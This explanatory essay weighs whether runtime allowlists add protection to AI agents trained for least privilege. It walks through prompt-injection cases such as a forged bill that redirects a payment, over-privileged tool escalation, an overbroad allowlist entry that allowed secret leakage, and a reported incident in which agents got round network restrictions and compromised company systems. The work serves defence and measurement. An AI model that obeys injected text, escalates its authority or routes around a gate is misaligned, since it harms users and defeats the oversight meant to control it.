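# Whether runtime allowlists add protection to AI agents already trained for least privilege

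## Excess authority in AI agents and two ways to limit it

A tool-calling AI agent is a large language model connected to software that can take actions, such as sending an email, querying a database, running a command, or moving money. The model only produces text, so when a task needs an action, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a function and supplies its arguments. An ordinary program then runs the function and returns the result to the model. An agent can complete a user's task and still do more than the task needed, for instance by opening unrelated files. An excess-authority action is one that uses more authority than the user granted or the task needs, even if the agent completes the task correctly.

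Developers can limit these actions in two ways. They can train the model further so that it rarely proposes them, and they can put a gate in front of the tools. A gate is a program outside the model that checks each call before it runs. The kind discussed here blocks every call that is not on an allowlist, a list of permitted tools and argument values.

### How a tool call works

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle behind every tool-using agent. The model receives tool definitions and emits a structured call, the host application executes the call, and the output goes back to the model, where it may influence the next call. The paper counts reads as well as writes as tool invocations, because fetching a private record requires somebody's permission just as a bank transfer does.

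Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside systems. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C. According to MCP's *Architecture overview*, the AI application is the host and connects to each server, a program that offers tools. The host sends a `tools/list` request and gets back each tool's name, description and schema, which formally describes the arguments the tool accepts. When the model produces a call, the application intercepts it, sends the tool's name and arguments to the right server in a `tools/call` request, and returns the result to the model. The model's call is only text until the application sends that request, so a gate can be placed before that step.

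The schema already restricts tool calls in a few of the ways a gate would. It can require that an amount be a number, or limit a value to a short list, as a weather tool in the MCP documentation does for units of measurement. But a schema normally stays the same whatever the user has asked for. The July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also requires servers to validate inputs and implement "proper access controls", but leaves each implementer to decide what is proper for a given task.

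A small example makes the difficulty concrete. A banking assistant has access to a customer's account, and the customer asks it to pay one electricity bill, which lies in a file. The bill is for 84.20 and comes from a company named City Power. The assistant has a tool for reading files and a tool `send_money(recipient, amount)`, which can pay anyone any amount. It also has `authorise_debit(company)`, which lets a company draw money from the account until the customer cancels the arrangement. The correct call, and one with excess authority, look like this:

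```
send_money(recipient="City Power", amount=84.20)
send_money(recipient="R. Dale", amount=84.20)
```

Both use the same tool, both satisfy the schema, and the assistant's credentials cover both. Only the task tells them apart.

### Least privilege, and why it depends on the task

The second call breaks the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a program or user should work with only the authority its job requires. The paper also defines the access control list, a list of the principals (users or other accountable entities) that may access an object. For a payroll program that does one thing every month, an administrator can set these permissions once, in advance.

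An agent's task changes with each request. If a list specifies only who may use an account, the assistant can use it to pay either City Power or R. Dale. Surapani and colleagues therefore check each action at the time of the call to see whether it falls within what the user delegated, because a valid credential alone doesn't establish that.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, turn the idea into arithmetic. They score every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: whether it changes state, executes code, reaches outside the environment, touches secrets, has broad effects, and leaves something behind that persists. For a whole run τ they keep the highest score on each dimension, which gives a vector z(τ). Each task x also has a "sufficient-authority envelope", z_req(x), the authority that is reasonably enough for it. The excess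 is

Δ(τ, x) = max(z(τ) − z_req(x), 0),

with the maximum taken separately on each dimension. Paying the electricity bill needs a change of state and an effect outside the assistant's own environment, so neither counts as excess. It needs nothing that persists. If a direct debit scored 0.8 on persistence (an invented figure) and the envelope allowed 0, the excess would be 0.8, even though City Power got its money.

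The six numbers are coarse. A payment to City Power and the same payment to R. Dale could well score the same on all six, and Tu and Tu use separate checks on the exact final state to catch such differences. They also concede that the envelopes rest on human judgement and may be wrong in places. Allowlists have the same weakness, because someone has to write down what a task needs.

### Where excess authority comes from

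Sometimes the model picks a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent answering a question about a calendar. A tool that reads only the calendar would be enough, but the agent uses a workspace-wide tool that also opens emails and files. Similarly, the bank's assistant might set up a direct debit to settle one bill. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if a less powerful tool would suffice and the agent has not yet ruled that tool out. To test for this, they built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six can do the job alone, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege one.

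A model may also start with the modest tool and escalate when something goes wrong. `send_money` times out, and the assistant turns to `authorise_debit` when it could have tried again. Yang and colleagues provoke this with transient faults, such as connection errors, that have nothing to do with permissions, and they find that the faults make over-privileged choices more common. Changing course after an error is not a defect in itself, though. The Model Context Protocol specification asks applications to pass execution errors to the model precisely so that it can correct its call and retry. The fault lies in escalating while a sufficient lower-privilege tool is still available. (A refusal from a gate can reach the model as an error too. Whether models respond to refusals as they do to timeouts is a separate matter, which connection errors cannot settle.)

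Prompt injection differs in that it needs an attacker, who plants instructions in content the agent will read to make it act against its user's wishes. The electricity bill might contain a line saying City Power's bank details have changed and customers should now pay R. Dale. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way round authorization and as a variant of the confused deputy, an old security problem in which an intermediary with real authority uses it for someone who has none. They point out that a tool is often both a thing to protect and a source of untrusted text. An inbox, for example, holds private messages, and any stranger can write to it. The bank assistant cannot avoid the attack by ignoring the bill, because the bill also contains the real payee and amount.

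A model that has learned to prefer lower-privilege tools has not necessarily learned to distrust a forged bill, and ToolPrivBench does not test for forged bills. Tu and Tu's training set covers both problems, with 548 of its 1,500 tasks devoted to what they call adversarial restraint.

### What training changes

Language models first learn from very large amounts of text. Post-training is any later change developers make to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Least-privilege training aims to produce a model that completes tasks with no more authority than they require, and developers have three basic methods for it.

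Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked examples, adjusting its weights to make similar output more likely. Yang and colleagues had a larger model write the examples, including reasoning that compares what each tool can access and distinguishes temporary faults from real limitations. Examples for a banking agent would show it paying the bill with one transfer to the right company, including cases where the transfer fails at first.

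In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being shown an example answer, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Yang and colleagues follow their fine-tuning with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and judges each against the others in its group. Their reward ranks completion with modest tools highest, accepts escalation after a serious try at the alternatives, and penalises most heavily an agent that goes straight to a powerful tool. Tu and Tu skip the fine-tuning and use a variant of GRPO with eight attempts per task. Their reward gives 0.60 for success and up to 0.20 for gathering the evidence the answer needs. It subtracts 0.20 times a measure of excess privilege, along with some smaller penalties. It also subtracts 0.75 times the severity of any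 action that their environment blocked, even though the blocked action did no harm.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request. A person or another model marks which response is better, and the algorithm raises the probability of that response relative to the other. A suitable pair here would be a run that pays the bill once and a run that sets up a direct debit to pay it.

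Whichever method the developer uses, training makes the assistant less likely to write `recipient="R. Dale"`. If the assistant writes the call anyway, the training does not stop the payment.

### What a gate changes, and how it differs from other controls

The gate acts one step later. For this bill, the allowlist might permit `send_money` only to City Power and only for amounts up to 84.20. The gate checks the proposed arguments against those values and blocks the payment to R. Dale, however persuasive the forged line in the bill was. It also blocks `authorise_debit`, because a deny-by-default rule blocks anything not on the list. This assumes that the list came from somewhere other than the forged bill.

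Several other runtime controls have similar names but work differently. One is hiding tools from the assistant. MCP allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so an assistant without `authorise_debit` in its list cannot choose it. Hiding works only on whole tools, however, so an assistant that is given `send_money` to pay the bill can also use it to pay R. Dale. An argument allowlist instead restricts the values a tool accepts, such as the payee.

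Sandboxing confines the effects of an action. Tu and Tu run commands in a container without administrator rights, and run MCP calls against services they can reset afterwards. This works well for code and files, but much less well for payments, which have to take effect outside the sandbox to be useful.

Human approval lets a person decide whether the agent may act. Model Context Protocol (2024) advised that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and the 2026 revision keeps that advice. A customer who reads "R. Dale" on the screen may well stop the payment, even in a case that no list anticipated. But people get used to saying yes. Tu and Tu cite a finding by Anthropic that users of its coding agent accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure does not prove that users were careless, but it was the background to Anthropic's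 decision to have a model handle approvals.

A model acting as judge reads the proposed call, usually with some of its context, and decides whether it looks safe. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a guard model just before tool execution. A judge can consider circumstances that nobody wrote into a list, but it can also be wrong about them, so its error rate should be measured, as should that of the agent it guards. An allowlist that compares arguments with fixed entries gives the same answer to the same call every time, and its mistakes come from errors in the list.

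### AgentDojo

Several studies relevant to gates use the same test environment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases for prompt injection, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it in more detail. The agent has an ordinary task to do in one of four simulated settings (an office workspace, a bank, a travel booking system or a Slack team chat). The benchmark pairs that task with an attacker's goal and puts the attacker's text where untrusted content would naturally appear, such as in an email or a file. Afterwards a fixed program checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the email went out or the money moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a plain user request, which helps to distinguish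 an agent that resisted an attack from one that could not have carried it out.

Researchers usually report two numbers from it: the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Neither means much alone, because a defence that blocked every call would stop every attack but complete almost no tasks. The number of cases has also changed, with more than 900 combinations of task and attack in the 2026 account, so results from different years may not cover the same set. A more serious limit for this question is that the attack score covers only injection, so it would not count an assistant that set up a needless direct debit without an attacker's involvement. Debenedetti and colleagues also described the attacks and defences in their first round as relatively simple.

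### The question of the added gate

Tu and Tu trained a model for restraint but still recommend keeping it behind permission gates, arguing that training cannot guarantee enforcement. That principle is hard to dispute, but it does not establish how much protection the gates add. Their main comparison does not measure this either, because the trained and untrained models both worked through the same broker, the program that checks and can block their actions. The difference between the models shows the effect of training, not of the broker.

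It is unclear how much a gate adds when training has already made the model likely to stay within its task. A gate can only stop calls that the model still proposes. If training has made excess-authority calls very rare, there may be little left to stop, while the gate still blocks some legitimate calls and causes some tasks to fail. But the remaining bad calls may cluster where training is weakest, under a new kind of attack or with unfamiliar tools, and a few of them may do serious damage.

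## What an allowlist guarantees and what it leaves open

How much protection a runtime allowlist adds to a trained agent depends on which calls it is certain to block and which harms it cannot prevent. Both depend on how the allowlist checks each call.

### Three calls through a deny-by-default gate

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) defines a small language for writing such checks. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A condition can compare a number with a limit, look for a value in a list, or match text against a pattern. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold. It can also specify a fallback for a blocked call, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message to the model.

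For the electricity bill, two rules are enough. In slightly simplified notation, and without the fallbacks, they are:

```
allow read_file   when { path = "electricity-bill.txt" }
allow send_money  when { recipient = "City Power", amount ≤ 84.20 }
```

Suppose the assistant reads the bill and then proposes three calls:

```
send_money(recipient="City Power", amount=84.20)
send_money(recipient="R. Dale", amount=84.20)
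authorise_debit(company="City Power")
```

For each call, the gate selects the rules for that tool and puts any forbid rules first. It then checks the rules in order against the call's arguments and applies the first one whose conditions all hold. If no rule matches, the gate blocks the call.

The payment to City Power meets both conditions of the `send_money` rule, so the gate passes the call on unchanged and the payment goes through. The payment to R. Dale fails the recipient condition, and no other rule covers `send_money`, so the gate blocks it. The gate also blocks the `authorise_debit` call because no rule covers it, even if the policy's writers never thought about direct debits. After each refusal, the model receives a message instead of a result. Progent's default message includes the reason and a request to try other tools or arguments and continue with the user's task.

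This policy contains no forbid rules, which matter more when several people set the rules. A bank might forbid any transfer above 1,000 for every customer, and Progent can apply that rule before the rules for a particular task, so the task's rules cannot allow a larger transfer.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes how a gate in AgentDojo handles a payment much like the R. Dale one. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the file contains an attacker's instructions to send money to a different account. The agent proposes a transfer of 50.0 to that account. The gate blocks the transfer because its rule requires a recipient whom the user has named or who already appears in the account's transaction history. The check doesn't use the injected text, so better wording wouldn't help the attacker.

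*aiAuthZ* (2026) used a similar list of known payees and concluded that any deterministic check with the same list would have blocked the same calls. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Write A(P) for the set of all calls that a policy P permits. In Progent's language, a call belongs to A(P) if at least one allow rule for its tool applies and no forbid rule does. The guarantee is then:

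If every call passes through the gate before it runs, and the gate applies P correctly, every call that runs belongs to A(P).

An allowlist's guarantee does not depend on how the model behaves, so it holds whether the model is well trained, badly trained, or completely controlled by an attacker.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, bases its argument on this property. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and leaves enforcement to a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each request under a policy. Every request must go through the monitor, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. The monitor and the policy must also resist tampering, and the paper counts the model among the possible attackers.

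The guarantee is that only permitted calls run, but a permitted call may still be harmful. The guarantee rules out excess-authority calls only if A(P) contains none for the task at hand. If someone mistakenly typed 842.00 into the rule, the assistant could overpay City Power tenfold even with the gate working correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user meant, and lists this as an open research problem. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent gets anything done, since an empty allowlist satisfies it.

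There is a further complication when the policy has to change during the task. If the customer says only "pay the bill", nobody can write "City Power" into a rule until the agent has opened the file. Progent lets a language model propose a revised policy P′ after a tool returns its result. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, then checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the revision permits nothing new. If so, the revision takes effect automatically. If not, it needs approval, which a developer can configure to come from a person or from fixed rules. Between approvals the permitted set can therefore only shrink:

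A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It prevents an injected instruction from quietly adding permissions, but it does not ensure that the remaining permissions are the right ones. Suppose the initial policy lets the assistant pay anyone. After the assistant reads the forged bill, a revision that permits payments only to R. Dale would narrow the policy, so the solver would accept it, just as it would accept one that names City Power. Progent's banking example avoids the problem by taking the account number from a tool that its designers treat as trusted.

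### A worst case and an average

Testing a trained assistant gives an estimate of how often it proposes excess-authority calls, not a guarantee that it never will. Suppose tests show that it proposes such a call in one task out of 1,000 (an invented figure). Over 1,000 independent tasks of the same sort, the chance of at least one such call is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. More testing would make the estimate more precise, but only for tasks like those in the test. An attacker has no reason to choose typical tasks, and can try many versions of a forged bill and keep using the one that works.

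Cryptographers have long separated these two kinds of claim, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI systems. The paper uses "completeness" for correct behaviour when no adversary is present. A system is secure only if every adversary with specified capabilities and limited computing power has a negligible chance of gaining an advantage. A benchmark average is relevant to completeness. A low success rate for known attacks is useful evidence about security, but it cannot cover attacks that nobody has tried.

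Villa and colleagues also note that safety training usually covers ordinary text in a few languages, while the model can read many more languages and encodings. An attacker may therefore find wording that the model understands but that does not trigger its trained caution. The gate compares `recipient` with "City Power" in the same way whatever language the forged bill is in.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, argue that withholding a capability differs in kind from persuading a model not to use it. Persuasion lowers the probability of misuse, which an attacker can try to raise again, while removing the tool makes that probability zero. Their system hides risky tools from the model until a trusted step, such as a payment confirmation, has recorded an authorisation. They tested it with a scripted worst-case agent that obeys an injected instruction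 whenever the target tool is visible. All the injections succeeded when every tool was visible, and none succeeded with the authorisation check in place.

The researchers repeated the test with seven commercially hosted models and 240 attacks on each. The rate of risky calls was again zero with the check. It was 25% for every model with a comparison filter, which showed the tools needed for the next step but ignored authorisation. This uniform rate is weak evidence about the models, because it matches the share of tasks (20 of 80) that the researchers had built with a risky shortcut, and their test harness forced the model to select a tool where the hosting service allowed it. The experiment confirms that the software hides the tools it should, but doesn't measure how often those models would make risky calls if they were free to decline.

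Iyer and Suresh Babu's test of how the gate fails is more informative. When an injection could write the authorisation record itself, attacks on the gated system succeeded 25% of the time. They also state that their method does not stop bad arguments to a tool once it is authorised, which is the usual limit of hiding whole tools. An argument allowlist applies their reasoning to individual arguments. Its protection differs in kind from that of training only for calls outside the list, because for calls the list permits, the gate adds nothing and the outcome depends on the model.

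### The objection that robust models are enough

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* grants that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it can take engineering effort, slow the agent and make it less useful. It still gives two reasons to keep the outside controls. First, instructions in natural language are ambiguous, so authorisation that relies on the model's reading of them is unreliable. Second, a model's behaviour can vary from one run to the next, and even a deterministic model can fail when an attacker alters the input. Adding a second model as a guard does not fully solve this, because attackers can get past both together.

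The argument from fragility seems stronger. Ambiguity is a problem for allowlists too, because somebody has to interpret "pay the bill" to write the rule. But a person can inspect an explicit rule, and if its author settles the interpretation before the agent reads any untrusted text, a forged bill cannot influence the rule.

Both reasons concern certainty, which is worth more for some actions than others. It could be worth a good deal for an irreversible payment, but it probably isn't worth many blocked tasks to prevent a mislabelled calendar entry.

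### Harm without a forbidden call

An assistant can do harm through text alone. After reading the forged bill, it could tell the customer that City Power has changed its bank details and that she should pay R. Dale herself. If she does, the gate has no tool call to check. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text output from Progent's scope. They also exclude attacks that stay within least privilege, such as planted text that leads an agent to favour the attacker's product among several valid options, so they dropped two AgentDojo attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

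Training can help a good deal here, because it affects everything the model writes. Least-privilege training may not be the right kind, though, because a reward based on how powerful the agent's actions are does not penalise false statements. Developers would need to reward accurate reporting and resistance to injected text as well.

### Permitted calls on bad evidence

A call can match the allowlist and still be based on a mistake. Suppose a rule allows a payment of 84.20 to City Power, which then withdraws that bill and issues a corrected one for 48.20. The rule still allows the payment of 84.20. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) gives a more serious example, in which an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. Every tool call could be within the agent's permissions.

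Zabolotnii proposes checking the evidence behind a call as well as the call itself. The agent may act only if the required information is fresh and traceable to its source, and a human approval lapses if the information, the rules or the proposed action changes afterwards. He tested the idea on 18 short scenarios. A version that tracked such changes gave the intended result in all 18, while one that checked only the current values did so in 12. Because he wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, the result illustrates the gap but doesn't show how often it matters.

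The source of an argument can matter as much as its value. One rule in *Environment Steering* (2026) permits a transfer only if the recipient's account appears in a bill that the agent fetched. Nobody has to name the payee in advance, but a forged line in the bill would satisfy the rule. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) instead tracks where each value came from, and its `send_money` tool requires a recipient from a trusted source. If the system treated the bill as untrusted, R. Dale's name would fail that test, and so would City Power's unless it also came from a trusted source.

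Training could teach the assistant to compare the bill with last month's payment or to fetch the bill again before paying. Tu and Tu's reward already gives some credit for gathering the necessary evidence. Such checks help only where a tool can supply the missing fact, and the gate will not detect it if the model skips them.

### Permitted calls that add up

The simplest combination is the same payment made twice. Two calls that each send 84.20 to City Power both pass, because each condition applies to one call at a time. Deleting the `send_money` rule after the first payment would block the second, and Progent's solver would accept the deletion as a narrowing of the policy. But the deletion has to be part of the policy's design, or the model that revises the policy has to propose it.

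Combinations of permissions are harder to see when several agents work together. Suppose one agent may add companies to a bank's list of approved payees, and another may pay any company on that list. Each permission makes sense for its own job. If someone tricks the first agent into adding R. Dale, the second can pay him without breaking any rule. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one by one misses this kind of authority, including that of an agent that cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access.

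Parisel proposes drawing a map of influence between agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages, provided their actions reach far enough across the organisation to exceed a threshold the security team sets. The analysis then counts the actions of every agent reachable by following the arrows as part of the first agent's effective autonomy. The map is deliberately pessimistic, because an arrow marks a possible influence and not necessarily an ability to command the other agent. As a design tool, it can show a team where a gate needs stricter rules or a human approver.

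For a single agent, training can discourage harmful combinations of actions if the reward takes the whole run into account, but this depends on how the run is scored. Tu and Tu's authority score keeps only the highest value on each dimension, so a second identical payment doesn't raise it. Their separate check on the final state could catch the duplicate. Training is less promising for combinations that span several agents, because each agent may do its own job correctly without knowing what the others can do.

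### Arguments that are hard to bound

`send_money` has a recipient and an amount, and both are easy to restrict. A shell runs whatever command the agent writes, and its only argument may be a string of text. That string could list a folder, delete it, send its contents elsewhere or start another program, so restricting it requires predicting what the command will do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a semantic gap, because the user cares about effects, such as keeping a password private, while the gate can check only the command's text.

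The paper describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but mistakenly let one common network command run without approval and with any arguments. The allowlist worked as written, but this entry was so broad that instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use the command to leak secrets from the developer's machine.

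Zabolotnii tested a similar weakness in checks on file writes, using 87 faulty changes by a coding agent and 87 harmless ones. One check looked only at the general form of the change and whether its declared file path matched the permitted patterns. It let through 62 of the faulty changes, including every one whose acceptable-looking path led elsewhere on the disk and every one with a secret hidden in its content.

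A fuller gate, which also examined where paths led and what the changes contained, let through 7. After he repaired it using the same cases, it let through none. Then a language model that had not seen the gate wrote 79 new faulty changes, and the repaired gate let through 35. That fell to 16 of 62 once he set aside faults in the test and problems the gate was never meant to detect. These cases were constructed, so they do not give a failure rate for real use, but they show that a perfect score can mislead when the same person writes the gate and its test.

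Payment tools can have loosely restricted arguments too. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes an AgentDojo attack in which the agent is told to transfer 0.01 with a subject line that discloses somebody's account. If `send_money` had a subject field and the City Power rule left it unrestricted, the assistant could put private information into an otherwise correct payment. *MetaPermit* has a language model judge whether the arguments fit the user's goal. This can cover text that no list could enumerate, but the decision again depends on a model's judgement.

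Training and an allowlist probably complement each other most when training reduces an agent's need for broad tools. Yang and colleagues trained models to choose a narrower tool when it was enough for the task. If an agent rarely needs a shell, its developer can leave the shell off the allowlist and fewer tasks will fail as a result. The remaining rules then cover tools whose arguments people can sensibly restrict.

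### Routes the gate does not cover

The assistant may be able to achieve the same effect with another tool. If it also has a browser that is logged in to the bank, a strict rule for `send_money` does not stop it from making payments through the website. Deny-by-default still requires a rule for the browser, but that rule may cover only web addresses, not payments.

Which tools the gate covers also depends on how a developer installs it. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its outside tools, without changes to the agent's code. Shi and colleagues point out that the proxy cannot protect built-in tools whose calls don't pass through it. Their alternative, a library inside the agent's code, can cover those tools but requires some changes to the agent.

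Some critics object more broadly that a sufficiently capable model will find a weakness in whatever confines it. An incident in July 2026 gave them a strong example. OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards disabled, got round network restrictions through a shared service and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the restrictions had never achieved complete mediation, because the service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf.

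That diagnosis is convincing, but it means that no escape through an uncovered route could count against the principle, because any such escape shows that mediation was incomplete. Developers need to know whether anyone can achieve complete mediation in a large system with many shared services. The paper concedes that this is difficult.

Training has an advantage here because a model that has learned not to seek a forbidden effect may hold back even when it finds a route nobody anticipated. For that, it must learn about the effect and not just the name of a tool. The wording of refusals could matter too. Progent's default message, which suggests trying other tools, is useful when the gate has blocked a legitimate call or an injection has distracted the agent. But if the rule exists to prevent a payment, the same message could lead a persistent agent to try paying through the browser. A developer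 could train the assistant to stop after such a refusal and ask the customer.

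## How the added protection is measured

To measure the added protection, researchers have to run the trained agent on the same tasks with and without the allowlist and compare the results. They can't infer it from the allowlist's guarantee alone, because it depends on how many forbidden calls the agent would have made without the allowlist.

### The four-cell design

A fuller experiment also runs the base model, meaning the same model before its least-privilege training. With the gate off and on for each model, there are four combinations, or cells. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, filled all four using AgentDojo tasks. In each cell, researchers record H, the share of tasks in which an excess-authority call actually ran, and U, the share of tasks that the agent completed. They can then calculate:

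marginal benefit = H(trained, off) − H(trained, on)

task cost = U(trained, off) − U(trained, on)

interaction = [H(base, off) − H(base, on)] − [H(trained, off) − H(trained, on)]

The interaction is the gate's benefit for the base model minus its benefit for the trained one. A large positive value means training already prevents most of what the gate would have stopped. If the value is close to zero, the gate is about as useful after training as before. An experiment that compared only the base model without a gate and the trained model with one could not separate the effect of training from the effect of the gate.

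H can fall simply because the agent does less. For example, an assistant that no longer makes payments can't make a wrong one. Yu therefore reports success separately for tasks that require a write (an action that changes something, such as a payment) and tasks that require only reading. An agent that has stopped writing will fail the write tasks but do as well as before on the read-only tasks.

Another check is to count completed writes, because an agent can commit fewer violations simply by doing less. In *NOMOS*, a gate cut violations from 188 to 40 over 456 simulated retail customer-service conversations, while the agent made almost as many writes (1.28 per conversation, compared with 1.34 without the gate). On airline tasks, the gated agent made only about a third as many writes as the ungated one, so any drop in violations there may be partly due to inactivity.

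### An example with 1,000 tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. Across 1,000 tasks, the base model attempts a call that uses more authority than the task needs in 10% of tasks, and the model trained for least privilege does so in 1%. The runtime allowlist blocks 90% of these attempts and misses the rest because some of its entries are too broad. It also blocks some legitimate calls, which causes 3% of tasks to fail.

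| Tasks with an executed violation | Gate off | Gate on | Violations the gate stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Trained model | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Per 1,000 tasks, the gate stops 90 violations for the base model and 9 for the trained one, so the interaction is 81. It loses 30 tasks with either model. The gate removes 90% of violations in both cases, so the percentage reduction alone would not show that it stops a tenth as many violations for the trained model while losing just as many tasks.

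If *a* is the attempt rate and *c* is the gate's coverage (the share of attempts it blocks), then the harm rate *H* equals *a* without the gate and *a*(1 − *c*) with it. The benefit is the difference, *a* × *c*. This assumes that a blocked agent doesn't cause the same harm another way.

The example also assumes the allowlist has the same coverage for both models, which may be wrong. Training could remove the crude attempts that the allowlist would have caught anyway and leave the ones it permits. If the allowlist caught only 3 of the trained model's 10 attempts, it would prevent 3 violations rather than 9. A trained agent may also run into fewer false denials if it has learned to use narrower tools. Researchers therefore have to measure both coverage and the allowlist's effect on task performance with the trained agent itself.

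### When the gate is worth its cost

Whether nine fewer violations are worth 30 failed tasks depends on how bad a violation is. Let h be the harm of one executed violation, measured in lost tasks, so that h = 5 means a violation is as bad as five failures. Let f be the share of tasks lost to false denials. Per task, the gate prevents harm of h × a × c and costs f. It is worth having when h × a × c is greater than f, or equivalently when

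h > f / (a × c).

For the base model the threshold is 0.03 / (0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.33, so the gate is worth having if a violation is at least about a third as bad as a failed task. For the trained model the threshold is 0.03 / (0.01 × 0.90), or about 3.3, so a violation has to be more than three times as bad as a failed task for the gate to be worth having.

When the assistant fails to pay the electricity bill, the customer probably spends a few minutes paying it herself. A payment to R. Dale that the bank cannot recover is much worse than four such failures, so the gate is worth having for payments. It probably isn't worth having to stop the assistant from opening one unnecessary file. If better training cut attempts to 0.1%, the threshold would rise to 33 failed tasks. A more accurate list that lost only 0.3% of tasks would bring it back to 3.3. The work of maintaining the list also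 counts against the gate, though it is harder to express in lost tasks.

To avoid choosing a value for h, some researchers report safe success, the share of tasks completed without a violation, which *NOMOS* calls safe completion. But this measure already implies a value for h, because a completed task with a violation scores zero, the same as a harmless failure. A violation can therefore never count for more than one lost task. In the example, the gate would raise safe success for the base model and lower it for the trained one, however much harm each violation did.

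Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, derives a similar rule for a single call. If p is the probability that the call is a violation, λ the price of a violation and w the cost of blocking a legitimate call, the gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

The left side is the expected harm avoided minus the expected loss from a mistaken refusal. Γ is the extra loss that blocking causes later in the task, for instance because the agent retries and the gate must handle a new call. When Γ is zero, this is the break-even comparison applied to each call. Γ is hard to estimate because it can't be determined from the call alone.

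### Attempts and executed violations

A gate may reduce executed violations without reducing attempts. In Yu's experiment, the base model still proposed forbidden calls in 39.2% of gated runs, although none of the attacks in those runs reached its goal. A researcher who compared only the number of attempts with and without the gate would wrongly conclude that the gate was useless. Attempts are still worth recording because they give the value of *a* and show what would happen if the gate failed.

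The formulas above count tasks with at least one violation, rather than individual calls, because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying the same payment five more times with small changes. If the gate blocked all six attempts, counting calls would record six successes for it, although at most one payment was at stake.

A model's written response is a poor measure of the harm it does through its tools. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same adversarial tasks in two forms. In one, a language model judged whether the written response went along with the attack. In the other, the agent had working tools in a sandbox, and a program checked for harmful changes. Of 347 cases of harm in the sandbox, 291 came from tasks where the written response had passed the judge's check. The two forms were run separately, so chance may explain some of the mismatch, but a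 text-only test would have missed much of this harm.

Even among executed calls, the scoring rule can change the measured violation rate by a factor of ten. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested 29 models with a file-deletion tool and a protected folder. The rule fixed before the experiment counted only delete calls that contained the protected folder's path, and the average violation rate was 1.21%. Counting calls that deleted a parent of that folder raised the rate to 12.9%, and counting any delete call raised it to 20.2%. All three figures come from the same 14,294 trials.

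Deleting a parent folder normally deletes everything in it, so the middle figure seems closest to the harm a user would care about. But Leong chose the rule behind that figure after seeing the data, which is a reason for caution. With the invented coverage and task loss from the example, the break-even would be about 2.8 lost tasks under the first rule and 0.26 under the second, so the decision about the gate could depend on the choice of rule alone.

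### Circular scoring

If researchers define a violation as any call that the gate would refuse, no violation can run with the gate on, so H(trained, on) is zero and coverage is 100% by definition. The measured benefit then equals the attempt rate, and the experiment provides no evidence about the list.

Yu counted violations using the gate's rules and also reported AgentDojo's own check of whether the attacker's goal had been reached. In one gated run of a comparison model, the agent created a calendar event that an attacker wanted. The gate allowed this because its rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, not for that event. Yu's count therefore included no violation for this run, but AgentDojo's check recorded the attack as successful.

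Circular scoring also counts the gate's mistakes as successes. Among the successful runs that Yu collected for training, 71 contained a call the gate would refuse. In 26 of these, the refused call was the action the user had asked for. One of the tasks, much like the electricity bill example, required the agent to pay an account whose number appeared in a bill file. If researchers score such a refusal by the gate's rules, they count a false denial as a prevented violation, which raises the apparent benefit even though the error lowers U.

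Checking a gate against a second set of rules can still miss errors. *NOMOS* compared its gate with a separate set of reference rules, which agreed with all 228 of the gate's refusals on airline tasks. But both used the same test for basic-economy tickets, so their agreement could not reveal errors in that test.

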